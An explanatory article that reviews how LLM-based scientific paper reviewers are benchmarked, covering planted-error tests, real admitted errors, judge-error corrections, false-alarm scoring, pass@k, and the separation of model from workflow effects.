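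Detection falls as distance grows, and *Beyond Imitation* takes this as evidence that distance measures severity. Distance could also measure how easy an error is to detect. A main claim usually appears in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an error that contradicts it conflicts with several passages, whereas a setting may appear only once. In one published example, at distance 3, GPT-4.1 changed the budget for a defence against adversarial images from 4/255 to 8/255 and the number of steps from two to five. Unless the paper gives those values elsewhere, a reviewer has nothing to compare them with. The pipeline has no separate step to check whether a reader could detect the change.

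### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

OpenAI's o3 judged whether each review had caught the contradiction. To measure its specificity, the researchers gave it reviews of unaltered papers, for which the right answer was always no, and it was correct 99.9% of the time. To measure its sensitivity, they identified by hand 50 reviews in which MLR had caught the contradiction, and o3 recognised 86.8% of them.

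The judge therefore reports too few detections. Let *θ* be the true detection rate, *p* the rate that the judge reports, *q*₁ its sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. A reported detection is either a real one that the judge recognises or a miss that it wrongly accepts:

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for *θ*:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

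This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. If o3 reports a detection rate of 50%, the estimate is

(0.5 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.999 + 0.868 − 1) = 0.499 / 0.867 = 57.6%

The result is less precise than it looks because the judge's sensitivity was estimated from only 50 reviews. That sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 94%, which puts the true detection rate between 53% and 67%.

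The specificity is also doubtful, because a review of an unaltered paper has little reason to discuss the point that the contradiction would have changed. In a harder test, the researchers used detailed outlines of the papers, which touch on more of the relevant points, and o3's specificity fell to 97.4%. The difference matters most when detection is rare. For the GPT-4.1 system, whose reported rate was 6.4%, the corrected rate is 7.3% with the first specificity and 4.5% with the second, so the reported rate could be too low or too high. The formula also doesn't apply directly to MLR's four-review score, because the judge had four chances to make a mistake on each paper.

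Comparing systems is even riskier, because the sensitivity comes only from MLR's reviews and o3 may match another system's comments more reliably. Suppose two systems each detect half of the errors, but o3 recognises 86.8% of one system's detections and 95% of the other's. Correcting both scores with the 86.8% figure would give 50% and about 55%, even though the systems detect the same share of errors.

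Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such errors grow as the denominator, Youden's *J*, gets smaller. *J* is 0.867 for o3 here, but in a test on biology questions it ranged from 0.09 to 0.53, depending on the judge and the model being graded. In that test, using the same correction for two models gave the wrong one as better, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference. When *J* is low, changing the formula may not help, and all the estimates are less trustworthy.

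### FLAWS: finding the passage

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) asks models to look for errors rather than write a full review. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each extracted claims from 623 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2025 and planted errors that would invalidate those claims. The same models then discarded errors that seemed invalid or too easy. As a last filter, each model searched for its own errors, and the researchers removed those it found. Only 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 survived every step, including compilation of the altered PDF. The benchmark uses one error per paper from each model's set, or 713 in all.

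Each tested model could return up to 10 suspicious excerpts, most important first. An error counted as found if an excerpt was similar enough to an affected passage or if an LLM judge accepted the match.

| Model | Found in first excerpt | Found in first 3 | Found in first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
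| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine excerpts, while the other three returned four or five. Wrong excerpts don't lower the score, so some of the advantage in the last column comes from making more guesses. A model can also score by pointing to the right passage for the wrong reason.

The automatic scoring was accurate. Where two human annotators agreed, it recognised 62 of 63 successful identifications and rejected 184 of 190 failures. Correcting for these error rates lowers GPT-5's score from 39.1% to about 37.7%.

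But the 39.1% was measured on errors chosen for being hard to find. At the last filter, GPT-5 found 53% of its own planted errors that were still in the pool, and these were removed. In the main test, which used PDFs and a more lenient scoring rule, it found 31% of the ones it had missed. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't find an error.

### Does faulty reasoning change the review?

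Dycke and Gurevych expect reviews of unsound papers to be more critical on average, but they don't require a review to name the error, because a reviewer has many things to weigh and can't mention everything. They took 133 accepted papers and had GPT-4o mini make 391 versions with faulty logic. Some turned a correlation into a causal claim, others added a conclusion that no result supported, and others weakened a result while leaving the conclusion unchanged. Another 540 versions had harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout.

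Twelve combinations of model and reviewing method, all now superseded, reviewed the originals and the altered versions. The researchers measured changes in the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. For all twelve, faulty logic changed none of these measures significantly more than harmless edits did.

To show that the test could detect a good reviewer, they also built an artificial one that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the paper's score. Its reaction was 1.70 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the best real system. But the artificial reviewer paraphrased one existing review each time, so little else in its reviews changed. For real systems, the statements in reviews written before and after a harmless edit had an overlap of only 0.27 to 0.57. With that much variation, the test could miss a reviewer that named only a minority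 of the flaws.

Newer models do better when they are scored on whether they name the error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including economics, genomics and mathematics. The best system was OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, which checks a paper passage by passage. It found 71.6% of all the errors and 70% of the reasoning errors, although there were probably few of the latter, since every system's score on them is a multiple of 10%. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors. These results are good evidence that LLM reviewers can detect some faulty logic, but they don't show that such flaws lower a paper's score as much as they should.

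### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Human raters read 50 insertions from the Contradiction Benchmark and judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the adjacent sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. A reviewer might notice a poor fit without understanding the science. *Beyond Imitation* argues that a contradiction may disrupt the text even when a person writes it, and that unnatural wording should make the test easier, so low scores still reveal a weakness. Its systems also generally found fewer of the real errors in withdrawn papers. But awkward text could partly explain high scores, such as MLR's 73% on main claims.

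Other designers try to remove the cues. Xi and colleagues found no surface inconsistencies in 118 errors that they checked by hand. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) plants flaws in descriptions of machine-learning experiments and rejects versions with unnatural prose or other giveaways. The typical edit changes 2% of the text. A model sees the original and altered designs side by side, once in each order, and must choose the original as the sounder one both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Models sometimes preferred a flawed design because it gave more detail or followed common practice. One model praised a design for disclosing an information leak that made the experiment less valid.

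This is closer to judging an experiment than to spotting a clumsy sentence, but a peer reviewer never sees the sound version next to the flawed one. The researchers also removed pairs that were easy for a group of models, so the 77.9% isn't a success rate for methodological flaws in general.

A passage altered to contain an error can read naturally and still be correct. The checks below used different people and standards, so their results are only roughly comparable.

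| Benchmark | Share that checkers judged to be valid |
|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, errors by GPT-5 | 97% |
| Xi and colleagues, errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% |
| Dycke and Gurevych | 90% |
| Ebadian and colleagues | 86% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 82.5% |

In a similar test for the AAAI-26 conference, Biswas and colleagues report that two checkers both accepted only 22 of 35 planted errors as valid. Invalid errors make high detection scores hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together detected 83.3% of the errors planted in their study, about the same as the share that checkers had accepted in the study's audit. Either the models had found nearly every valid error, or some of the changes they detected were harmless. The audit covered only 40 errors, too few to tell which.

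### When models write the errors

Models wrote nearly all of these errors, and other models then looked for them. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the two may share biases, in which case the planted errors would be ones LLMs notice easily, and the scores would overstate how well the systems find what human experts care about. Filtering can have the opposite effect, as in FLAWS, where each model removed the errors it could find. Xi and colleagues use two models to write errors and, when ranking the systems, leave out results where a model searched for its own. This prevents a model from gaining an advantage on errors it wrote, but doesn't remove the effect of biases that LLMs share. Errors written by subject specialists would be a better check, but would be harder to produce in large numbers.

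### When the original is online

The unaltered papers are usually public, so an AI reviewer with web access could download the original and compare the two versions. *Beyond Imitation* admits that this would defeat its benchmark. It also notes that an ordinary search won't find the planted errors directly, because nobody has discussed errors that were created for the benchmark, and it ran its own system without a literature search.

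A model may also remember the original paper from training. Xi and colleagues chose papers first posted after January 2025 to reduce this risk, but one of their five models has a stated knowledge cutoff of March 2025, and models released since then may have been trained on all of them. But memory doesn't always help. In one failure that Ebadian and colleagues describe, a model claimed to recall the original paper, misquoted it and chose the flawed design.

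### What is difficult to plant

Omissions are harder to plant than false statements, but it is possible. The models found nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, so he began deleting information as well. He removed one paper's statements about pre-registration (recording the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions, both of which a careful reviewer would ask about. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

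Deleting a sentence is still different from leaving out an experiment. When a paper lacks a control, the reviewer has to work out what the control should have been, and reasonable reviewers may disagree about whether it was necessary. Novelty and importance are even harder to judge because they depend on more than the paper's text. A planted-error test gives no credit for comments about novelty or other concerns with the paper as a whole. When Nguyen and colleagues grouped comments on real conference papers by topic, humans had written 80% of the comments of this kind, compared with 39% of all comments.

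The designers mostly accept this limit. Xi and colleagues present FLAWS as a test of one subtask, highlighting suspicious passages for a human to check. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a failure is more informative than a pass, since a system that overlooks faulty logic under controlled conditions will also overlook it in real papers, while one that passes may still do badly on them. That argument is sound only if the planted flaws are valid and no harder to detect than real ones. Nguyen and colleagues consider recall of planted errors necessary but not sufficient, because a useful review must also put the serious problems first and engage with the paper's contribution.

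## How should real errors and false alarms be scored?

Instead of planting errors, researchers can collect papers whose authors have admitted a mistake. These errors are realistic, but a paper with one admitted error may contain others. When an AI reviewer reports a problem the authors haven't admitted, someone has to decide whether to count it as a false alarm.

### A list of admitted errors

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors. The researchers started with a dataset of 14,000 withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers discuss flaws in published papers. They used GPT-4o to discard comments that didn't point to a specific section, figure, equation or table, then those that nobody could check from the paper alone. They then limited the set to recent papers, nearly all from 2024 or later, which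 left 273 candidates. They kept an error only if the paper's own authors had acknowledged it by replying on PubPeer or withdrawing the paper. One group of annotators then confirmed that each error was visible in the archived PDF, and a second group audited their work.

The final list has 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures, 18 data inconsistencies and 9 other errors. The authors had corrected 59 of them and retracted papers over the other 32.

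Ten models, all since superseded, received the text and images of each paper and had to list every error with its location. A reported error counted as a match only if it gave a listed location and GPT-4.1 agreed that it described the same error. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average recall of 21.1% and precision of 6.1% over eight runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in recall with 10.1%. *Beyond Imitation* objects that the prompt told models to look for errors, so the test measures their raw ability to find errors, not how well a review system works.

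### What if the list is incomplete?

SPOT counts every report that doesn't match a listed error as a false alarm. The averages imply that o3 made about 315 reports per run, or roughly four per paper, and that 19 of them matched. If 30 of the other 296 described real errors that nobody had listed, precision would be 49/315, or about 16%. The true recall would be unknown, because the list would probably also be missing some errors that o3 didn't find.

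These counts are approximate. Son and colleagues also report that o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single run, which by their definitions should equal o3's recall. That figure gives about 17 matches in 275 reports.

Son and colleagues base their case for treating the list as complete on experts' readings of the reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on five papers. Most of the reports the experts discussed were misunderstandings. For example, o3 flagged a contradiction in a materials-science paper that recommended an acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and then used 0.2 M. The first figure is the concentration in the final mixture, and the second is that of the acid before mixing. The experts noted only one genuine unlisted error, a surface area given in square centimetres per gram instead of square metres per gram. Son and colleagues conclude that models are highly unlikely to find genuine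 errors missing from the list.

Five papers are not much evidence, and some of the published reports suggest there were more real errors. One of the five papers argues that human carbon dioxide emissions hardly affect the climate. Its listed error is a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs a natural one. o3 found this error and also reported that the paper confuses the few years a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air with the much longer time a raised concentration takes to fall. If o3 described the paper correctly, that is a serious and well-known mistake, but SPOT counts it as a false alarm. In a paper on polymer films, both models reported two conflicting values for the conductivity of the untreated material, and the experts' published comments don't address this.

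In an appendix to the SPOT paper, Son and colleagues concede that their list may omit some true errors and recommend a second review by experts. They also advise anyone who doubts that the list is complete to rely on recall rather than precision. An author's admission is good evidence that a listed error is real, but it doesn't mean anyone has searched the rest of the paper.

### Asking experts about the unlisted reports

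Specialists could judge a random sample of the reports that match nothing on the list. If they checked 100 of o3's 296 unmatched reports and found 10 real errors, the estimate for all 296 would be about 30, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 52. o3's precision would then lie between about 11% and 23%. The specialists should not know which system wrote each report, and mixing in some matched reports would show whether they recognise errors that the papers' authors have already admitted.

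Scoring each output as either real or false loses information. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations a paper fails to mention, which is a looser task than finding errors. The study classified 100 of the system's outputs that had matched nothing in the reference list. It judged 27 to be plausible limitations that nobody had recorded, and 40 to be valid concerns that were too specific to match. Another 20 repeated limitations the paper had already stated, and only 13 were factually wrong. A precision score based on the list would have counted all 100 as false alarms.

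Experts' findings are safer for measuring precision than recall. Adding every confirmed report to the list of known errors would favour systems that report a lot, as in PRISM. Recall is easier to compare if it counts only errors that authors had admitted before the test.

*Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also uses withdrawn papers. Because expert time is expensive, it has several LLM judges vote on whether a model found the known problem. Its precision estimate is rough because it has no gold standard for the other problems a model reports. The estimate also leaves out cases in which a model reports nothing, since precision is then undefined, so a model gets no credit for reporting nothing when it has no useful findings.

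### What experts found in published papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these expert checks. The researchers built a checker that calls GPT-5 twice. The first call lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. The second removes false alarms and marks the mistakes that could affect a paper's results or mislead readers. On 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR, the checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The researchers then checked all 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%.

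Unless the papers' authors had already admitted these mistakes, SPOT's rule would have counted all 263 as false alarms.

GPT-5's 83.2% precision isn't directly comparable with o3's 6.1% on SPOT, because Bianchi and colleagues also counted minor mistakes, such as a paper that gives 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. The human checkers rated 86 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, so about 27% of the reports were both correct and important. That figure is fairer to compare with SPOT, whose errors all led to a correction or retraction, although a substantive mistake doesn't always lead to either. Severity was also harder to agree on than correctness. Of the 76 confirmed mistakes that the GPT-5 checker marked as substantive, only 62 were among the humans' 86.

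The 83.2% may not apply to other papers, because the researchers drew the 60 from papers in which the checker had reported at least one substantive mistake. They also verified the reported mistakes themselves, so they had an interest in the result. If the figure held for all 2,500 papers, the average would fall from 4.66 reported mistakes per paper to about 3.9 real ones. But the checker found only 60% of 90 errors planted in a separate test. If it also misses 40% of natural mistakes, the true average would be about 6.5.

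Confirming a reported error can take effort. One paper included a theorem that its neural network gives different graphs different representations, and the checker objected to a step in the proof. A theorem can be true even if a step in its proof is faulty, so the human reviewer showed that this one was false by constructing two different graphs, each with two unconnected nodes, that receive the same representation.

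Some false alarms came from errors in converting papers from PDF to text. In one case, the conversion lost a square root, and the checker reported the resulting formula as a mistake. Son and colleagues had the same problem with a mathematics paper, where o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both initially reported faults that the conversion had created. After the researchers improved the conversion, o3 reported no errors in the paper, although its authors had withdrawn it because of one.

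Smaller checks have given mixed results. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. One of these was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a mistake in the proof of a theorem. Five out of five is consistent with a true precision as low as 48%, and nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

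Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, disputes the claim that Claude Opus 5.5 found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers, a count based on detailed checks of 659 papers. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the reports on papers he knew. The first report on the list was about a claim that simulations of galaxies match observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. Durrett, a computer scientist, concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own. The examples are a good reason not to trust the total, but a few reports on papers that one expert happened to know can't show what share of the 872 is wrong.

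heise online's *No more calculation errors?* cites a figure from Nature of about 10% false alarms for the Black Spatula Project, which used models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 to look for errors. Precision probably also depends on the subject and the type of error. On unaltered papers, for instance, Zubeldia and colleagues found that reports about mathematics were the least reliable.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

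*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much higher score on part of SPOT. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) divides a paper into possibly overlapping groups of pages, each with a common theme, and assigns more computation to the dense ones. Separate agents then check each group in depth, with the full paper as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch invented papers or theorems.

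SPOT offers some support for having a model concentrate on one part of a paper. When Son and colleagues showed models only the page with the error, recall rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 for o3. The test covered 36 errors, none from the equation and proof category, and showing only that page also gave away the error's location.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on the 26 mathematics and computer-science papers in SPOT with errors in equations or proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors, and PAT, using the same model, found 26.

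| System | Errors tested | Rule for a match | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one run (2025) | All 91 | Same location and same error | 21.1% |
| o3, one run (2025) | 37 in equations or proofs | Same location and same error | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call (2026) | 29 in equations or proofs | Logically equivalent description | 55.2% |
| PAT with Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 29 in equations or proofs | Logically equivalent description | 89.7% |

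Jayaram and colleagues print the original 21.1% beside their own results but warn that the numbers are not directly comparable, partly because they left out the duplicated figures, which o3 never found in its eight runs. The 33.6% in the second row is a fairer baseline, though it includes a few errors from other fields.

The other reason is that the graders apply different rules. Under SPOT's rule, a model can explain an error correctly and still fail because it names the lemma where the problem starts, while the error is listed under the theorem that depends on it. Son and colleagues acknowledge that an author's note may not mention every result that an error affects. PAT's grader, also an LLM, decides whether the model's description of the error is logically equivalent to the listed one. This is fairer to correct answers, but it could accept a vague objection that resembles the right one.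 One of the study's authors audited every grade, which should have caught obvious mistakes, although an independent auditor would have been better.

It's unclear how much of the rise from 33.6% to 55.2% comes from the newer model and how much from the new rule, because nobody has published results from both graders on the same set of reports. Grading can affect scores a great deal. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) had experts review answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong. Most of these cases involved grading mistakes, faulty reference solutions or unclear questions. After the experts corrected or removed the faulty items, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

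The comparison between PAT and the single call is more reliable, because both used the same model, papers and grader. PAT missed only three errors, so the single call found at most three that PAT didn't, while PAT found at least ten that the single call didn't. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, even with only 29 errors.

Data leakage is harder to rule out. SPOT's papers were recent when Son and colleagues tested models from early 2025, but a model released in 2026 may have been trained on the withdrawal notices. PAT's final agent can also search the web, where some of these notices explain the error. Jayaram and colleagues mention no safeguard against leakage in their account of the test.

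They also don't report PAT's precision on these papers or how many problems it flagged. A system that flagged every theorem could find 26 of the 29 errors and still be useless. PAT probably doesn't do that, since most authors who tried it found it helpful, but its 89.7% recall would be the same if it did. Jayaram and colleagues argue that a single LLM call for each new preprint would have caught more than half of these errors before submission. That may be true, but the preprints' authors would also have had to read the false alarms, and the study doesn't show how many there would have been.

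### Why repeated runs raise recall

An LLM can find an error in one run and miss it in the next. Pass@*k* is the share of errors that a model finds in at least one of *k* runs. If a model found a particular error in *c* of *n* runs, the estimated chance that *k* of those runs would include a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An error that a model found in two of eight runs has a pass@4 of 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The model's score is the average pass@4 over all the errors.

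o3's score on SPOT rose from 18.4% with one run to 37.8% with four. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%. The gain was smaller because the errors vary in difficulty, and more runs don't help with the ones o3 never finds.

Each run also adds false alarms, which pass@*k* does not count. Four runs of o3 would produce about 1,260 reports on the 83 papers and find about 34 of the listed errors. If the unmatched reports rarely repeated each other, precision by SPOT's rule would fall from 6.1% to less than 3%. In a similar example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model reports 10 problems per run, and each run has a 10% chance of including a critical error. After ten runs, a person would have to check about 100 reports to find, on average, one critical error. The chance of finding at least one is about 65%.

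This is why PAT coordinates its calls and merges their results. But its score should be compared with the pooled results of several Gemini 3.1 Pro calls as well as with a single call, because four runs doubled o3's score on equations and proofs from 33.6% to 67.5%. Pooling different models has the same drawback as repeating one, and Litvak pooled every system's output but did not measure false alarms. Repeated runs could also improve precision if a system kept only the problems it reported more than once, though it would then lose real errors it found only once.

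### Limiting the number of reports

People reading the reports have limited time, so it may be more useful to measure how many known errors appear in a system's first *m* reports on each paper. Xi and colleagues scored models this way on FLAWS. They call the limit *k*, but it is the number of reports, whereas the *k* in pass@*k* is the number of runs.

Suppose system A makes five reports per paper and finds 30 of SPOT's 91 errors, while system B makes 20 per paper and finds 45, but only 25 of those are in its first five reports on each paper. An editor who can check only five reports per paper should choose A. Someone checking an important proof might read all 20 and choose B. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar difference between real systems on conference papers, where one made an average of 3.7 comments and another made 19. Overall recall would not compare these systems fairly for a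 reader with time for only a few comments.

With a fixed limit on the number of reports, extra runs help only if the system can merge the results and rank the real errors near the top. The limit also makes an incomplete list of known errors less of a problem, because recall at a fixed number of reports can be calculated from that list alone, while recall at fixed precision requires someone to judge whether every report is correct. An incomplete list can still do some harm, since a real but unlisted error may displace a listed one, especially when the limit is one or two reports.

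A single limit may not suit every paper. Ten reports could be too many for a four-page note and too few for a long proof, so a benchmark could publish results for several limits or set the limit by length. Wrong reports within the limit don't lower a system's score, so experts would still have to check a sample to measure precision. With a limit of five, though, each system could submit at most 415 reports on SPOT's 83 papers. The test should also include papers with no known errors, because otherwise a system gains nothing by reporting fewer problems when a paper is sound.

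## How can the model's contribution be separated from the workflow's?

Google's Paper Assistant Tool found many more errors than a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, so the tool's score reflects its workflow as well as the model. To separate the two contributions, researchers have to run several combinations of model and workflow, and even then they may not be able to express each contribution as a single number.

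### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest experiment changes either the model or the workflow and keeps everything else the same. Researchers can compare two models with the same prompt, tools and number of calls, or run one model in two workflows. Each result applies to the workflow or model that was held fixed. In a factorial (or crossed) design, researchers run every model in every workflow, so they can also see whether a workflow helps one model more than another.

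*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines a leaderboard of AI coding agents where each entry pairs a model with a scaffold, meaning the workflow around the model. The median gap between best and worst scores was 15.6 points for the same model with different scaffolds, and 12.0 points for the same scaffold with different models. The scaffold therefore looks at least as important as the model. But each team chose its own pairing, and a team that worked hard on its scaffold may also have picked the best model available. Chance and later revisions also affect scores, since repeat submissions of the same pair differed by a median of 5.4 points.

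*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) shows how misleading such data can be. Across all runs on one coding benchmark, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability, but most of those runs used a model and a scaffold that appeared in no other run. Where several models were each run with several scaffolds, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variation, the scaffold for 5% to 14%, and the particular pairing for 4% to 5%. These percentages depend on which models are in the sample. Adding one very weak model would increase the models' share, even if the other systems stayed the same.

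*ProReviewer* (2026) makes a partly similar comparison for peer review, scoring reviews from 0 to 1 on qualities such as technical depth. Reviews from the AgentReview workflow averaged 0.16 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.44 with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Keeping Llama but replacing AgentReview with AI-Scientist-v2 raised the average only to 0.18. The choice of workflow could still matter more with a stronger model, because a workflow may need a capable model before it can help.

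### Why a model has no fixed share of a score

The score of model *i* in workflow *j* can be written as

scoreᵢⱼ = average + modelᵢ + workflowⱼ + interactionᵢⱼ

The interaction is the part of a score that the usual effects of the model and the workflow, added together, don't explain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that the workflow's shared effect cancels when researchers compare models under the same conditions. The interaction remains, so the gap between two models can still differ from one workflow to another.

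Zubeldia and colleagues provide a clear example. They measured how many planted errors two models found in astrophysics papers, with a very short prompt and a very long one:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt | Gain from the long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 25.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 0.8 points |
| Gain from using GPT-5.5 | 48.6 points | 24.0 points | |

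Going from the worst combination of model and prompt to the best adds 49.4 points. If a team changes the model first, while still using the short prompt, the model accounts for 48.6 of those points, or 98%. If it switches to the long prompt first, the model accounts for 24.0, or 49%. Averaging the two orders gives the model 36.3 points, but a user would not see that gain with either prompt.

The interaction can also be large in other kinds of work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a test of three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by 0.267, and one scaffold tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, each combination was tested on 15 tasks, so a difference of 0.267 amounts to four tasks.

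*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also crosses models with scaffolds, and says that the results therefore show the contribution of each directly. This is true for the effect of a particular change in a particular setting. But when the effect of a scaffold depends heavily on the model, a single average for either one hides the differences a user cares about.

### Twelve reviewers and 357 planted errors

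The two-by-two table comes from a larger benchmark that Zubeldia and colleagues published in November 2026. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July. All were 20 pages or fewer and newer than the training data of the models they used. They made four versions of each paper, one clean and three with planted errors. Each altered version had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, which left 177 errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

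Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error changed the top of a range in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, while a blatant one said that 40% of some models were physically impossible and the other 75% acceptable. The levels are not comparable between types of error. In machine learning, the reviewers found 71% of the subtle general errors, which include typos, and 45% of the clear ones, such as a method that contradicts the results.

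The twelve reviewers were:

- Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each called once with a short prompt and once with a long one (six systems)
- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7 with each of the same two prompts (two systems)
- three publicly available AI reviewers
- Skepthical, a multi-agent reviewer built by Zubeldia and colleagues themselves

The short prompt only asks for a referee report. The long one contains almost 6,000 words of instructions taken from Skepthical's agents. Three LLM judges from different companies voted on whether each review had found each error. Other checks, most of them also LLM-based, determined which problems reported in the clean copies were clearly false.

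| System | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, astrophysics | False alarms, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
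| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The false-alarm columns show what share of a system's reports on clean papers were clearly false. This share can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. In machine learning, the long prompt cut GPT-5.5's false alarms from 12 to 9, but it also cut total reports from 131 to 69, so the share rose.

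With the short prompt, the best and worst models differed by 48.6 points in astrophysics and 52.8 in machine learning. The long prompt roughly halved both gaps, mostly because Gemini improved. Of the public reviewers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 40.7% of the astrophysics errors, although it reads only the first 15 pages. The other two, both small open-weight models trained for reviewing, found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

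### Having tools and using them

Claude Code can run Python, use computer algebra and download papers from arXiv with either prompt. With the model and tools fixed, the long prompt still raised its detection rate by 32.2 points in astrophysics and 38.9 in machine learning. The astrophysics logs help explain why. With the short prompt, the agent read the PDF and replied. With the long one, it typically took nine turns, and across all the papers it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts.

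The effect of the tools therefore depended on the prompt. With the short prompt, the share of errors Claude Code found was lower than that of a single call to the same model, by 7.9 points in astrophysics and 9.4 points in machine learning. With the long prompt, its share in astrophysics was about 8 points higher. The clear gains were for errors in numbers (12.0 points) and mathematics (16.4 points), which a script can check. In machine learning, where the papers contained fewer equations, no difference between Claude Code and the single call was statistically significant with the long prompt.

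Zubeldia and colleagues tested all three models with both prompts but ran only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, so their results don't show whether the same tools would help GPT-5.5. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found about as many errors in a single call as Claude did with tools.

Claude Code also never downloaded a cited paper in the astrophysics runs, even though it could. Skepthical has to, because one of its modules picks important claims that rely on other papers, downloads those papers and has a model check whether they support the claims. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning, it found 53.3%, fewer than Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, which found between 57.8% and 60.0% with the long prompt.

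This is partly because the machine-learning errors were easier to recognise from general knowledge. Claude classified 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning as detectable without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. One example is a famous method credited to the wrong source. This difference accounts for only about a quarter of the single calls' improvement. The models were also better at the machine-learning errors that seemed to require the cited paper, so they probably knew that field's literature better.

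Even in astrophysics, retrieval's share of Skepthical's lead is uncertain. Skepthical identified 21 citation errors, but only 11 of them appeared in the section written by its citation module, and other modules may have found some of those 11 as well. Retrieval could therefore have added between 0 and 11 detections. Running Skepthical without the citation module would show how many, but Zubeldia and colleagues did not do that.

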